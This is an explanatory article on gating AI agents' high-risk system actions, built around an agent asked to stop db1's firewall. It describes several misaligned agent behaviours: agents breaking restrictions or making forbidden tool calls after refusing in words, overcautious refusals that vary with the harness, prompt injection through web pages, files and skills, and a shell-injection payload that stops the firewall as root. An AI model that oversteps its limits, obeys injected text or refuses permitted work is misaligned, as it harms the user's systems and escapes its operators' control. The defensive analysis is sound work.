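# Gating high-risk system actions by AI agents: vetted functions, sandboxes and safer alternatives

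## What happens when an AI assistant is asked to turn off the firewall

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, an ordinary program carries it out, and the model reads the result and proposes the next one. People use agents to write software, answer mail and administer servers, and the access an agent needs to repair a server is enough to ruin it. Gating means putting a check outside the model that allows or blocks an action before it takes effect. The check can be a list of permitted functions, a restriction in the operating system, a set of rules or a human being, and engineers disagree about which of these to rely on. Much of what they propose goes back to the 1970s and 1980s, when the untrusted party was a person at a terminal.

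OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works on its owner's files, shell and online accounts, has been adopted quickly since it appeared in November 2025. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by May 2026, and counts over 100 entries for it in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

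### From a sentence to a command

Suppose a server, db1, runs the database system PostgreSQL, which listens for connections on port 5432 (a port is a numbered entry point on a machine). A colleague's machine at 192.0.2.15 cannot connect. The user who has to fix this asks an assistant with access to db1 to "turn off the firewall on db1."

The user's sentence goes first to the harness, the ordinary program around the model. Pirch and colleagues describe the steps for OpenClaw and its relatives, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness assembles a system prompt from the agent's standing instructions, tool descriptions, stored memory and session history. It then appends the user's sentence and sends the list of messages to the model. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments. Here the operation is "run a shell command" and, on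 a Linux server that uses firewalld, the argument is `sudo systemctl stop firewalld`. The harness parses the request, runs the command, appends the output to the list and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished, or after a maximum number of steps.

Linux then checks whether the account has permission to stop the firewall, which only an administrator may do. The `sudo` tool lets an account with limited rights use administrator rights for one task, so if the harness runs under an account that may use `sudo`, the firewall stops. The operating system has no record of who wanted this or why. The model is the only component in the whole path that could have evaluated whether the request had merit.

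A host firewall runs on a single machine and checks each packet of network traffic against a list of rules, mostly about addresses and ports, to decide whether to pass or drop it. Once it is off, any machine with a route to db1 can reach every program on db1 that listens on the network. That includes PostgreSQL, as intended, but also other services, such as a monitoring page or a cache that somebody installed without a password because the firewall protected it. If the company has a second firewall at the edge of its network, the machines that gain access are mostly colleagues' computers, including any that already carry malware, but if db1 has a public address, the whole internet gains access.

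Turning off the firewall may also not fix the connection. By default, PostgreSQL accepts connections only from its own machine, and it keeps a separate list of the addresses that may log in. If either setting is the cause, the colleague still cannot connect, and db1 now has no firewall.

### Four origins of one command

The string `sudo systemctl stop firewalld` can reach the harness with at least four different histories behind it.

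Sometimes the user understands what stopping the firewall does and has a good reason to do it. An administrator may be replacing firewalld with another firewall, or db1 may be a test machine with no outside connection. Stopping her would be a false block. The gate should require at most a confirmation and a log entry.

The user in the db1 case asks to turn off the firewall because he wants his colleague to connect, and people blame the firewall when a connection fails. Asking him whether he is sure won't help much, because he already is. The assistant can help more by reading the rules, checking whether the firewall is the cause and, if it is, adding one rule that allows 192.0.2.15 to reach port 5432.

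The request to turn off the firewall may also come from outside the company. Suppose the user only wanted to know why a connection fails, and the agent, searching for the error message, opens a forum page that says AI assistants must disable the firewall before continuing. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a web page, file or message as an instruction even though its user never gave it. It works because the page ends up in the same list of messages as the user's own words. *SingGuard-NSFA* (SingGuard Team, Ant Group, 2026) cites two real cases: EchoLeak, in which a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out sensitive documents, and a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let an attacker run code by injection. The agent should refuse and show the user where the instruction came from. It should not offer a narrower rule, as it would to a mistaken user, because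 one open port for one address may be enough for an attacker.

The agent may also try to stop the firewall without being asked. Suppose the user has asked it to connect 192.0.2.15, two attempts have failed, and stopping the firewall might clear the error. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) sorted the operational failures of coding assistants by type. Broken constraints and instructions made up 40.4% of the incidents, destructive operations 24.5%, and bypasses of authorization 18.3%. These are shares of known failures, not failure rates, but they are consistent with an agent that finishes a task by breaking a restriction when it should have found another way. Here the agent needs a refusal that gives a reason, so that it can try a different approach, and the user may never need to know about it.

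So the same command calls for four different answers, and a check that looks only at the command cannot choose among them. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for shell commands that receives the command and some facts about the file system but, by design, neither the user's request nor the conversation. It has to treat the command the same way whether it came from the administrator at her test bench or from the poisoned forum page.

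*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) argues that refusals now depend mostly on the wording of the request, and should instead rest on verified facts about the environment together with the user's stated intent. For example, an agent asked to hack into wikipedia.org would first check whether that name leads to Wikipedia's servers or to a local test machine. A similar check on db1 would show whether it is the test bench or the production server. It would not show whether the instruction came from a mistaken user or from the forum page, so the harness also has to keep track of where each instruction came from.

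### Three tests for a high-risk action

Most actions an agent takes on a server don't need gating. An action is high-risk if it weakens a protection, is hard to undo, or goes beyond the task. All three are matters of degree, as some commands on db1 show.

| Action on db1 | Does it weaken a protection? | Can the user undo it? | How far does it reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the firewall's status | No | Nothing to undo | No further than the output |
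| Adding one rule for 192.0.2.15 on port 5432 | Slightly | Yes, by deleting the rule | One machine and one service, both part of the task |
| Stopping the firewall | Yes, all filtering on the host | The setting yes, the consequences perhaps not | Every listening service, every machine with a route |

Reading system files usually carries little risk. Liu and colleagues score reading a system file well below writing to it, so that their checker doesn't interfere with routine diagnosis. They make an exception for files that hold secrets, because reading those can itself cause harm. A list of firewall rules is less sensitive than a password, but it would interest an intruder, so pasting it into a public bug report is riskier than showing it to the user.

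A test of whether stopping a firewall can be undone has to cover the consequences as well as whether the service can be restarted. `sudo systemctl start firewalld` brings the service back in a second or two, but it does not restore rules that someone added by hand and never saved. If a stranger copied the database while the firewall was down, no command on db1 can undo that.

The single rule weakens protection only as much as the task requires, provided the address really is the colleague's. The same rule would let an attacker in if the address had come from an injected page. The tests assess the action but not whether the request is genuine.

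### Why the model's own refusal is not enough

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but training and evaluation have focused on refusals in text. A model can decline a request in its message and still make a tool call that carries it out.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often that happens. They gave six models mock tools in six fields of work, including infrastructure. Among the models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. Each field had seven scenarios in which the user wanted something forbidden. Five used a jailbreak, a prompt that tries to talk the model out of its rules, and two asked directly. Every scenario ran under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to verify authorization before any call, and one that urged it to call tools proactively. With control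 tasks, variants and repeats, this made 17,420 usable runs. For this score, a program with fixed rules, rather than another model, decided which calls were forbidden.

A run x counts as text-safe, T-safe(x), if the final message refuses and gives away no personal data. It counts as tool-safe, TC-safe(x), if the model attempted no forbidden call. The gap is the case where the first holds and the second fails:

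GAP(x) = T-safe(x) ∧ ¬TC-safe(x)

All six models sometimes refused in words but attempted a forbidden call anyway. Under the safety prompt, this still happened in 219 runs, or roughly one in twenty. The highest rate was for GPT-5.2 under the prompt that encouraged tool use, where it attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs (79.3%) in which it refused in words. Under the same prompt, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%. Infrastructure was one of the two worst fields. With the neutral prompt, the models stayed tool-safe there in 21% of runs on average, with Claude at 49% and DeepSeek at 5%.

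One run from that field resembles the db1 case. The prompt tried to get Claude to act as an "evil confidant" that ignores access rules. In its reasoning, Claude identified the trick and decided not to play along, but then concluded that it could use the tools anyway because they had their own access controls. It requested four production secrets, including the database password. A gate was active in that run and blocked the requests, which would otherwise have succeeded.

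Adding safety instructions to the system prompt raised the share of tool-safe runs from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. Claude's lead is partly an artefact, because it made no tool calls in 74% of its neutral runs, and a run without tool calls counts as tool-safe. Among neutral runs with at least one call, each of the six models was tool-safe only 11% to 24% of the time. The models tried forbidden calls about as often when those calls were blocked as when they weren't, though the experiment was too small to rule out a drop of less than 10 to 13 percentage points.

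These numbers may overstate the harm. The mock tools returned data to anyone who called them, while a real system might have required a login. Tool calls also come before the final message, so in some of the 219 runs the model may have retrieved the data and then decided not to share it. This second caveat applies less to db1, where the firewall is already off by the time the model apologizes.

The data date from February 2026, but later work found that the problem persists. *Behavior Beyond Text*, published in October 2026, gave 2,304 prompts to five models and compared their behaviour in chat with their behaviour when they had tools. In the worst cases, models made tool calls to carry out 66% of the requests they refused in chat. Cartagena and Teixeira had suspected that safety training shapes the text a model writes but leaves its choice of tool calls partly untouched, though they could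 not test this from the outside. *Behavior Beyond Text* examined the internal signal behind refusals and found it weaker during action selection in four of the five models. A weaker signal also predicted an unsafe call, but restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models. The suspicion therefore seems partly right, but something else about having tools seems to contribute too.

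Models also refuse when they shouldn't, and whether they do can depend on the harness, the program that runs the model. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested agents in simulated office software whose interface displayed a warning that authentication was disabled. In the OpenClaw harness, GPT-5.4 treated the warning as a reason to stop and refused in 39 runs, but in the Codex harness it saw the same warning and continued. A safeguard that varies with the harness is still worth having, but it isn't reliable enough to protect a production server on its own.

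### What the older security literature supplies

The untrusted party with legitimate access is a much older problem than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write programs on it. Any of them might be malicious. His panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of authorized uses. It has to meet three requirements:

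- nobody can tamper with it;
- every access goes through it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's example of failure is GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system was running, including when the system acted on the program's behalf, so some accesses went unchecked. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

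Pirch and colleagues treat the language model as that malicious user, and the same requirements apply. The model meets them all poorly when it monitors itself, because injected text can alter its behaviour, its refusals do not cover every tool call, and nobody can test it completely. A system prompt instruction against firewall changes has the same weakness, since later text can override it. A separate gate on db1 is also weak if the agent can use its own `sudo` rights to edit the gate's configuration.

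Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, collected eight design principles for protection. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of rights the job needs. They justify it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accident or error, so it applies to a mistaken user or a hasty agent as well as to an attacker. Unrestricted `sudo` would let the db1 job do anything, when it needs only to read the firewall's rules and perhaps add one.

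Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and listing what the system permits (an allowlist), rather than starting from full access and listing what it refuses (a denylist). The argument for an allowlist is that users soon complain if a legitimate command is missing, whereas a dangerous command missing from a denylist causes no visible problem until it runs. A denylist might block `systemctl stop firewalld` but still allow `nft flush ruleset`, which deletes the filtering rules and leaves the service running.

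The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had a special licence to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler's licence was valid. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to state which one it was using. He proposes using capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a thing and carry permission to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

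An agent on db1 is in a similar position to the compiler, and arguably a worse one. It holds the user's rights and reads text from the user, log files and strangers on the web. The compiler had the name of its statistics file built in, separate from anything a user typed. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, trusted and untrusted text share one context, and the operating system still detects only a valid account with valid rights.

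There are four main views about where the missing check should go. The first puts it in the choice of tools, so that the agent can call only vetted functions, which are small programs that someone has written and tested in advance, each for one operation within fixed limits. The second puts it around the running command. The model may write any command, but a sandbox limits the files, network and privileges that the command can reach. The third puts it between proposal and execution, where a program compares each action with a written policy. The fourth puts it at the same point but sends doubtful cases to a second model or a person. Its advocates argue that no rule written in advance can distinguish the administrator at her test bench from the user who is about to make a mistake.

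## Letting the model call only vetted functions

If a model can only choose an operation from a finite list, no wording can make it carry out an operation that isn't on the list. This is the main argument for vetted functions, also known as secure function blocks. Suppose the agent on db1 has these five and nothing else:

- `read_firewall_rules()`
- `read_postgres_settings()`
- `test_connection(source, port)`
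- `allow_inbound(port, source, minutes)`
- `revoke_inbound(port, source)`

None of the vetted functions stops the firewall, so the model has nothing to call even if the user insists, a forum page contains an injected instruction, or the model concludes that stopping firewalld is the quickest way to finish. If it makes up a function named `stop_firewall`, the harness finds no such name and returns an error.

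The argument doesn't depend on the model's judgement, which is useful because the models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested often attempted calls they had refused in words. Limiting the model to vetted functions also makes it feasible to meet Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor, that people can analyse and test all of it. A programmer can thoroughly test five short programs, but not every command that a model might write in a shell.

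### Command lists in sudo and PowerShell

Administrators have long restricted each other in this way. The `sudo` tool reads a file that lists who may run which command, on which machine and under which account. An entry for the agent on db1 could look like this:

```
agent db1 = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/firewall-cmd --list-all
```

It lets the account `agent` run one command as root, the Linux administrator account, without a password. The command prints the firewall's rules.

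According to the sudo manual that Arch Linux publishes, a sudoers entry that names a program without arguments permits that program with any arguments. An administrator who writes only `/usr/bin/systemctl` so that the agent can restart PostgreSQL therefore also lets it run `systemctl stop firewalld`. To permit only the restart, she needs to write `/usr/bin/systemctl restart postgresql`. She can also add a digest, a short fingerprint of the program file, so that `sudo` won't run the file if somebody has altered it. A user with write access to the file may still be able to get around this by replacing the file after `sudo` checks it and before it runs.

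Programs that can start other programs are also a problem. The text editor `vi` can open a shell, and if `vi` runs as root, so does the shell. The `NOEXEC` tag prevents this on systems that support it.

Denylists also rarely work as intended in `sudo`, according to an older version of its manual distributed with CentOS Linux. A user who may run all but a few commands can, for example, copy a forbidden program and run it under another name.

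Microsoft's *Just Enough Administration* (2016) introduced a more elaborate version for Windows, called JEA, as part of Windows Management Framework 5.0. JEA restricts what a person can do in PowerShell, the Windows command shell. In Microsoft's example, a company's DNS server, which translates names into addresses, runs on the same machine as the domain controller, which manages the company's accounts. Without JEA, repairing the DNS server requires administrator rights on that machine, and those rights give control over the whole domain. With JEA, the DNS administrator logs in with an ordinary account. Her session runs the permitted commands under a temporary privileged account, and a transcript records what she ran.

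The list is in a role capability file. A role for a Windows server that runs PostgreSQL could contain the following:

```
VisibleFunctions = 'NetSecurity\Get-NetFirewallRule'
VisibleCmdlets   = @(
    'Get-Service'
    @{
        Name       = 'Restart-Service'
        Parameters = @{ Name = 'Name'; ValidateSet = 'postgresql-x64-16' }
    }
)
```

The holder of this role can read the firewall's rules, see which services are running and restart one service, PostgreSQL. `ValidateSet` lists the values a parameter can take, and `ValidatePattern` permits any value that matches a pattern. Anything the configuration files don't explicitly allow is unavailable, according to Microsoft's *Define role capabilities for a JEA endpoint*, so the file doesn't need to mention `Stop-Service` to block it. A wildcard such as `*-Service` would allow `Stop-Service`, which is why Microsoft advises against wildcards.

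If a condition is too complicated for a set or a pattern, the administrator can write her own function and put it on the list. Microsoft's *JEA Role Capabilities* warns that the body of such a function is not subject to the session's limits and can run commands that the user could not run directly. The checks she writes into the function are then the main protection.

### One function in full

On db1, the agent most needs the function `allow_inbound`, which opens one port to one address for a limited time. The comments in the Python version below mark the steps that any vetted function goes through.

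```
OFFICE = ip_network("192.0.2.0/24")

def allow_inbound(port, source, minutes):
    # 1. types
    if type(port) is not int or type(minutes) is not int:
        refuse("port and minutes must be whole numbers")
    if type(source) is not str:
        refuse("source must be text")
    try:
        address = IPv4Address(source)
    except ValueError:
        refuse("source must be a single IPv4 address")

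    # 2. values
    if port != 5432:
        refuse("only port 5432 can be opened")
    if address not in OFFICE:
        refuse("source is outside the office network")
    if not 1 <= minutes <= 60:
        refuse("minutes must be between 1 and 60")

    # 3. state of the system
    if not firewall_is_running():
        refuse("firewalld is not running")
    if not listens_on_network(port):
        refuse("PostgreSQL accepts only local connections")
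    if count_temporary_rules() >= 3:
        refuse("three temporary rules are already open")

    # 4. the change
    rule = (f'rule family="ipv4" source address="{address}" '
            f'port port="{port}" protocol="tcp" accept')
    run(["/usr/bin/firewall-cmd", "--zone=public",
         f"--add-rich-rule={rule}", f"--timeout={minutes}m"])

    # 5. the result
    if not rule_is_active(rule):
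        refuse("firewalld did not add the rule")
    log_success(port, address, minutes, rule)
```

`refuse` writes the reason to the log, returns it to the model and ends the call. The short helper functions that query firewalld and the operating system need the same care as the rest of the code. If one crashes, the call should fail closed, ending without making any changes.

The value checks produce results like these:

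| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `allow_inbound(5432, "192.0.2.15", 30)` | Adds the rule for 30 minutes |
| `allow_inbound(22, "192.0.2.15", 30)` | Refuses, because port 22 is for remote logins |
| `allow_inbound(5432, "0.0.0.0/0", 30)` | Refuses, because this stands for every address on the internet |
| `allow_inbound(5432, "203.0.113.9", 30)` | Refuses, because the address is outside the office |
| `allow_inbound(5432, "192.0.2.15", 0)` | Refuses, because firewalld treats zero as no time limit |

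The function also checks the state of db1, because a call with valid values can still be pointless or unsafe. If PostgreSQL still has its default setting, a new firewall rule would not help the colleague. The function then refuses the call and identifies the actual fault, which the model can report to the user. The limit of three rules stops the agent from opening the port to the whole office one address at a time.

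The function adds one rule with an expiry time, so nobody has to remember to delete it. It then checks in firewalld whether the rule is active. An active rule doesn't guarantee that the colleague can log in, so the agent would call `test_connection` to check that. The log entry should record the time, the user whose session made the call, the three arguments, the text of the rule, its expiry and the outcome. The log should also include refused calls, since ten attempts in a row to open port 22 are a sign that something is wrong.

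Only root can change the firewall, and the agent's account is not root. The administrator can connect the two with one `sudo` entry:

```
agent db1 = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/allow-inbound
```

This time she deliberately leaves out the arguments because the program checks them itself. Only the function has the privilege, and the model can use it only in the ways the function permits, as long as the agent's account has no other `sudo` rights and cannot write to the program file.

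The function passes its arguments to `firewall-cmd` as a list of separate items. A careless programmer might instead join everything into one line of text and give the line to a shell:

```
"firewall-cmd --add-rich-rule='rule family=\"ipv4\" source address=\"" + source + ...
```

Now suppose that the function doesn't check `source`, and that the model, following an injected page, supplies this value:

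```
192.0.2.15'; systemctl stop firewalld; #
```

The single quote ends the text of the rule, the semicolon starts a new command, and the `#` makes the shell ignore whatever follows. The first command fails. The second stops the firewall, and it runs as root because the function does. The model can therefore run any command as root through a function that was meant to keep it away from root.

Web programmers know this mistake as SQL injection, where a visitor types part of a database command into a form. They solved it with parameterized queries, which send the command and the values to the database separately. Microsoft's equivalent advice for JEA is not to feed user input to `Invoke-Expression`, the PowerShell command that runs text as code. `allow_inbound` also puts the address inside the text of a firewall rule, which is written in a small language. This is safe because the function converts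 the model's text to an address and writes the rule from that address, which can't contain a quotation mark.

### The Finite Action Calculus

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give this design a formal description. They work at Los Alamos National Laboratory and are mainly concerned with research assistants that read papers, send email and keep notes. Their Finite Action Calculus has four parts:

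F = (A, T, P, σ)

- A is a finite set of action types, such as the five functions on db1.
- T is a type system for the parameters. It determines, for example, that `minutes` is a whole number.
- P is a set of policy predicates, which are conditions that an action either meets or doesn't, such as "fewer than three temporary rules are open."
- σ is the authorization function. It takes an action a, its parameters and the context, and returns either allow or deny.

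The context, ctx, includes the user's identity, the session the request belongs to and the source of the data. On db1, σ(allow_inbound, (5432, 192.0.2.15, 30), ctx) returns allow if the checks pass and deny if three rules are already open. The model has no way to express a call to `stop_firewall` because that function is not in A.

An action goes through three phases. In the propose phase, the model writes a proposal in the calculus's syntax. In the decide phase, a program that contains no language model evaluates σ. In the execute phase, a trusted adapter turns an approved proposal into the real tool call, which the model never writes itself.

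Bhattarai and Vu then state a theorem that if σ is implemented correctly, no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action outside A, or an action for which σ(a, params, ctx) = deny. They define a correct implementation as one that is deterministic, is applied to every action and uses no language models.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, which are that the model can affect the system only by making proposals, that σ returns the same decision for the same proposal in the same context however persuasive the surrounding text is, and that a denied proposal never reaches an adapter. In practice, the theorem is useful mostly as a list of assumptions to verify.

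The assumption that σ sees every action is the easiest to break. If the harness also offers a shell tool, or if the agent's account has its own `sudo` rights, the model can bypass the gate and the theorem no longer applies.

A policy might require the user's confirmation before `allow_inbound` runs. The harness has to get that confirmation directly from the user. If it relies on the model to report it, a page containing injected instructions can also make the model report a confirmation that the user never gave.

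The adapters matter as much as σ, although the theorem puts conditions only on σ. In the shell string example, σ could correctly approve a call to `allow_inbound`, and the adapter would still stop the firewall. Bhattarai and Vu include the adapters in the code that has to be trustworthy, along with the parser, the policy engine, the program that labels data, and the log. They recommend keeping all of this code small and writing it without any language model.

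Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only actions the policy forbids. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security, which means nothing the policy denies happens, from overall safety, which means nothing harmful happens. A user who is allowed to send email can still send something harmful. On db1, `allow_inbound` could pass every check and still open the port to a colleague's machine that carries malware.

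Permitted actions can also do harm when repeated or combined. An agent that calls `allow_inbound` again each time the rule expires in effect makes the rule permanent. Microsoft describes a similar problem in JEA. One role allows `Remove-Item` and another gives access to the file system. Each may be reasonable alone, but a user who holds both can delete arbitrary files. JEA also resolves conflicts between roles in the user's favour, so if one role restricts a parameter to certain values and another doesn't restrict it, the restriction disappears.

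Bhattarai and Vu deal with some combinations by labelling data. In their example, an attacker hides an instruction in a PDF, telling the assistant to email him the user's private key. Reading files and sending email are both on the list, but the key is labelled "confidential," and σ denies any email that contains confidential data unless a separate, logged step has released it. Under another of their rules, if the latest input is untrusted, the assistant can't read confidential resources until the user confirms. A similar rule on db1 could require confirmation before `allow_inbound` runs in a session that has read a web page. Labels don't catch the agent repeatedly renewing an inbound rule, because that requires a check on the history of calls.

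Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that writing a good σ is hard. They compare deciding whether an arbitrary action is safe to deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no program can do in general. They conclude that a gate should enforce conservative, human-written policies, even though it will sometimes block legitimate work. They aim for false blocks on fewer than 5% of ordinary tasks, a loss of less than 10% in task success and a median delay under 50 milliseconds. They report no measurements, so it isn't known whether a system can meet all three targets at once.

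### AnovaX and the ALICE-FIT assistant

*AnovaX* (Sinha, 2026) describes a working voice assistant that runs on the user's own computer, a Windows 11 laptop. Google's Gemini model turns a spoken request into a plan in a fixed format, and a Python program checks the plan and carries it out. The plan can use only eleven tools: they open an application, type text, press keys, search the web or YouTube, take a screenshot, give the time or the date, wait, speak, and pass part of the task back to the planner. No tool runs shell commands, and the whole plan fails if it names a tool outside the list.

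Sinha adds a denylist of roughly thirty patterns, which the program compares with the user's words and all the text in the plan. The list includes `sudo`, `regedit` and `netsh`, a Windows tool that can change network and firewall settings. The program rejects the plan if it finds a single match. It also allows at most eight steps per plan, two levels of sub-plans and twenty steps in total for one request.

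The denylist blocks some harmless requests. Because "password" is one of its patterns, AnovaX refuses to type a reminder to change a password. The denylist also misses PowerShell's own command for turning off the Windows firewall, which doesn't contain the word `netsh`. Since the program checks each piece of text separately, a forbidden word typed in two halves could also get through. Sinha acknowledges that a denylist is the weaker kind of filter and says that the list of tools provides most of the protection.

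In a small evaluation, Sinha tried thirteen kinds of request five times each and counted a request as working if it succeeded at least four times. All twelve everyday requests worked, and AnovaX refused the only request it should have refused, "delete my downloads folder." The results show that a short list of functions is enough for simple desktop tasks, but they provide little evidence about security because Sinha did not test injected instructions or a determined attacker.

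AnovaX also has no equivalent of the last step in `allow_inbound`. It sends keystrokes without looking at the screen, so if an application opens late or a dialog box appears, the text can end up in the wrong window and AnovaX will still record the step as done. This is mostly annoying on a laptop, but on a server, an agent that wrongly records a port as closed could leave it open for months.

A more cautious design comes from particle physics. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assistant to help operators diagnose faults in the Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT). FIT signals when a collision has happened in ALICE, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. ALICE can't record physics data without FIT, so operators watch it around the clock.

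In the first phase, the assistant can only read measurements, alarm histories and approved documents. It runs on a network with no internet connection, so it can't take instructions from the poisoned forum page, though it could still take them from a poisoned document. Later, the team would add what they call Quick Commands, which are procedures that experts have approved in advance, with limits on their parameters. One example is resetting a particular group of electronic boards under conditions known to be safe. Each command would be a separate program that the team can test by itself.

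The assistant would only propose a Quick Command, giving its reasons and showing the operator the low-level operations it will carry out. The operator, who needs the right role even to see the command, then confirms or declines. If the operator confirms, the command service checks the detector's state again and blocks the command if, for example, the beam is in an unexpected condition or another alarm conflicts with it.

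It makes sense for the service to check the detector after the operator confirms the reset, because the operator may take several minutes to decide and the beam can change in that time. `allow_inbound` on db1 should likewise check the firewall after any confirmation.

The ALICE-FIT assistant is a proposal and has no results yet. Mermer and colleagues plan to measure how accurate its recommendations are, how quickly operators find a fault, how often they have to intervene by hand and how much they trust the assistant. These measures mostly concern the quality of its advice. Once the Quick Commands exist, the team would also need to count how often the checks block a safe command or let a harmful one through.

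### When one function is too general

A list might contain only one function, `run_command(text)`. The list is finite and the function's one parameter has a clear type, so the theorem of Bhattarai and Vu still applies. But the guarantee protects against very little, because the text can be `systemctl stop firewalld` or any other command. How much a list excludes depends at least as much on the parameters as on the number of functions.

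AnovaX has this problem in a milder form. Two of its eleven tools type text and press keys, although Sinha writes that the model never touches the keyboard, and a person at a keyboard can do almost anything. A plan could open PowerShell, type the command that turns off the firewall and press Enter. Windows would normally block the command, since an ordinary PowerShell window doesn't have administrator rights. That protection comes from the operating system, not from the list of tools, and it disappears if somebody runs AnovaX as an administrator.

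Most overly general functions are harder to spot. Microsoft gives the example of an administrator who wants to let someone view shared folders. The command is `net share`, so she permits `net.exe`, which can also add the user to the administrators' group. The cmdlet `Get-SmbShare` also shows the folders but can't make the user an administrator. Microsoft's examples of risky commands also include several that start programs indirectly, for instance by creating a service or a scheduled task.

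A useful test for a function is whether anything will later interpret its argument as a program, a query or a configuration file. If so, the function is as powerful as whatever interprets it. On db1, for example, a function `run_query(sql)` that connects as a database superuser would let the model start programs on the server through PostgreSQL's `COPY ... TO PROGRAM` command. A function `write_file(path, text)` that runs as root is worse, since the model can use it to rewrite the `sudo` list.

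A list can also become general after it is written, if the agent can change it. Pirch and colleagues compare tools to system calls, the fixed set of operations through which a program requests services from the operating system. On a Unix-like system, nearly every attempt to read a stored file passes through one such call, `read`, whose arguments are limited in size and type. OpenClaw and similar agents have no equivalent. Their skills, add-ons that anyone can publish, may read a file with `cat`, `grep`, `sed` or a program of their own. A malicious skill can also replace a trusted tool by changing the search path, the list of directories in which the system looks for a program. The agent then calls the tool by its usual name, but the replacement runs instead of the version the developers tested. This is why the `sudo` entries above, and the call to `firewall-cmd` inside `allow_inbound`, give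 the full path to each program.

Pirch and colleagues tested what happens without such an interface. In one test, they put an instruction to run a command into a file and asked the agent to read the file. OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw ran the command, but IronClaw, the agent designed primarily for security, did not. In another test, a skill came with an extra program for the agent to download and run. The same three agents ran it; the test did not apply to IronClaw. The agents used an open-weight Qwen model, and the researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. With GPT-5.5, OpenClaw no longer ran the command in the file, but it still ran the downloaded program.

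They recommend keeping the set of tools fixed while the agent runs, having the harness track where each tool came from and check its arguments, and routing file writes, network access and password use through narrow interfaces instead of a general shell. NemoClaw does part of this by limiting which paths the agent can use, but it still lets a skill register new tools.

Defenders of vetted functions agree that a general-purpose function defeats the list's restrictions, but they answer that nobody has to include one. Bhattarai and Vu argue that every useful deployment restricts its agent somehow, and that the choice is between limits the model has to infer and limits the system enforces. An organization can add a function for any legitimate purpose, as long as the function doesn't allow free-form execution. Sinha deliberately makes adding a tool slightly laborious by requiring changes in three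 places, so that the downside of a longer list stays visible.

The reply is convincing for db1 when the task is to connect one colleague, because five functions cover it. It is less convincing for unusual faults that nobody wrote a function for, which critics say make up most of server administration. When no function fits, the agent can write out the command and leave the user to run it under his own account. An administrator with a good reason to stop the firewall loses perhaps ten seconds. But a user who is mistaken about the firewall may paste the command into his terminal, where none of the checks apply.

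## Letting the model write any command inside a sandbox

Suppose the agent on db1 has opened port 5432 to 192.0.2.15, and the colleague's connection now works but drops every few minutes. Nobody wrote a vetted function to diagnose this. To find the cause, the agent might search the PostgreSQL log for the times of the disconnections, write a script that compares them with the system log, and compile a small test program that holds a connection open. Each step depends on the result of the one before. Whoever wrote the function list would have had to predict every step, and adding a function that runs any script would let the agent bypass the list.

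With sandboxing, the model can write any command, and the operating system or a virtual machine limits what the command can reach. This also helps against commands that a denylist such as AnovaX's misses, because a sandbox ignores the command's text and checks each operation when a process attempts it. A forbidden write to `/etc/passwd` fails whether it comes from a shell command, a Python script or a program the model has just compiled.

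Sandboxes also reduce how often people have to approve commands. David Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains that in September 2025, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users could either approve nearly every command, even those that only read a file, or let Codex run everything unchecked. Few people still read requests carefully after dozens in a day. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a sandboxed Codex works without asking while it stays inside the sandbox's boundary and requests approval when a task has to cross it.

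### How the operating system enforces the limits

A process can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can deny the request. To sandbox a command, the harness starts it with restrictions that the kernel enforces. Any process the command starts inherits these restrictions and can't remove them. If the agent runs `git`, which triggers a script that calls a download tool, the kernel applies the same restrictions to all three.

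On macOS, the mechanism is Seatbelt, which takes its rules from a profile such as this one:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ann/project"))
(deny network*)
```

When two rules match, the later one applies, so the command can write only in the project folder and has no network access. The profile starts from full access to keep the example short. A stricter profile would start with `(deny default)` and list what the command needs, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised.

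Linux has several mechanisms that developers combine. The program bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the system:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --proc /proc \
      --bind /srv/project /srv/project \
      --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      bash -c "$COMMAND"
```

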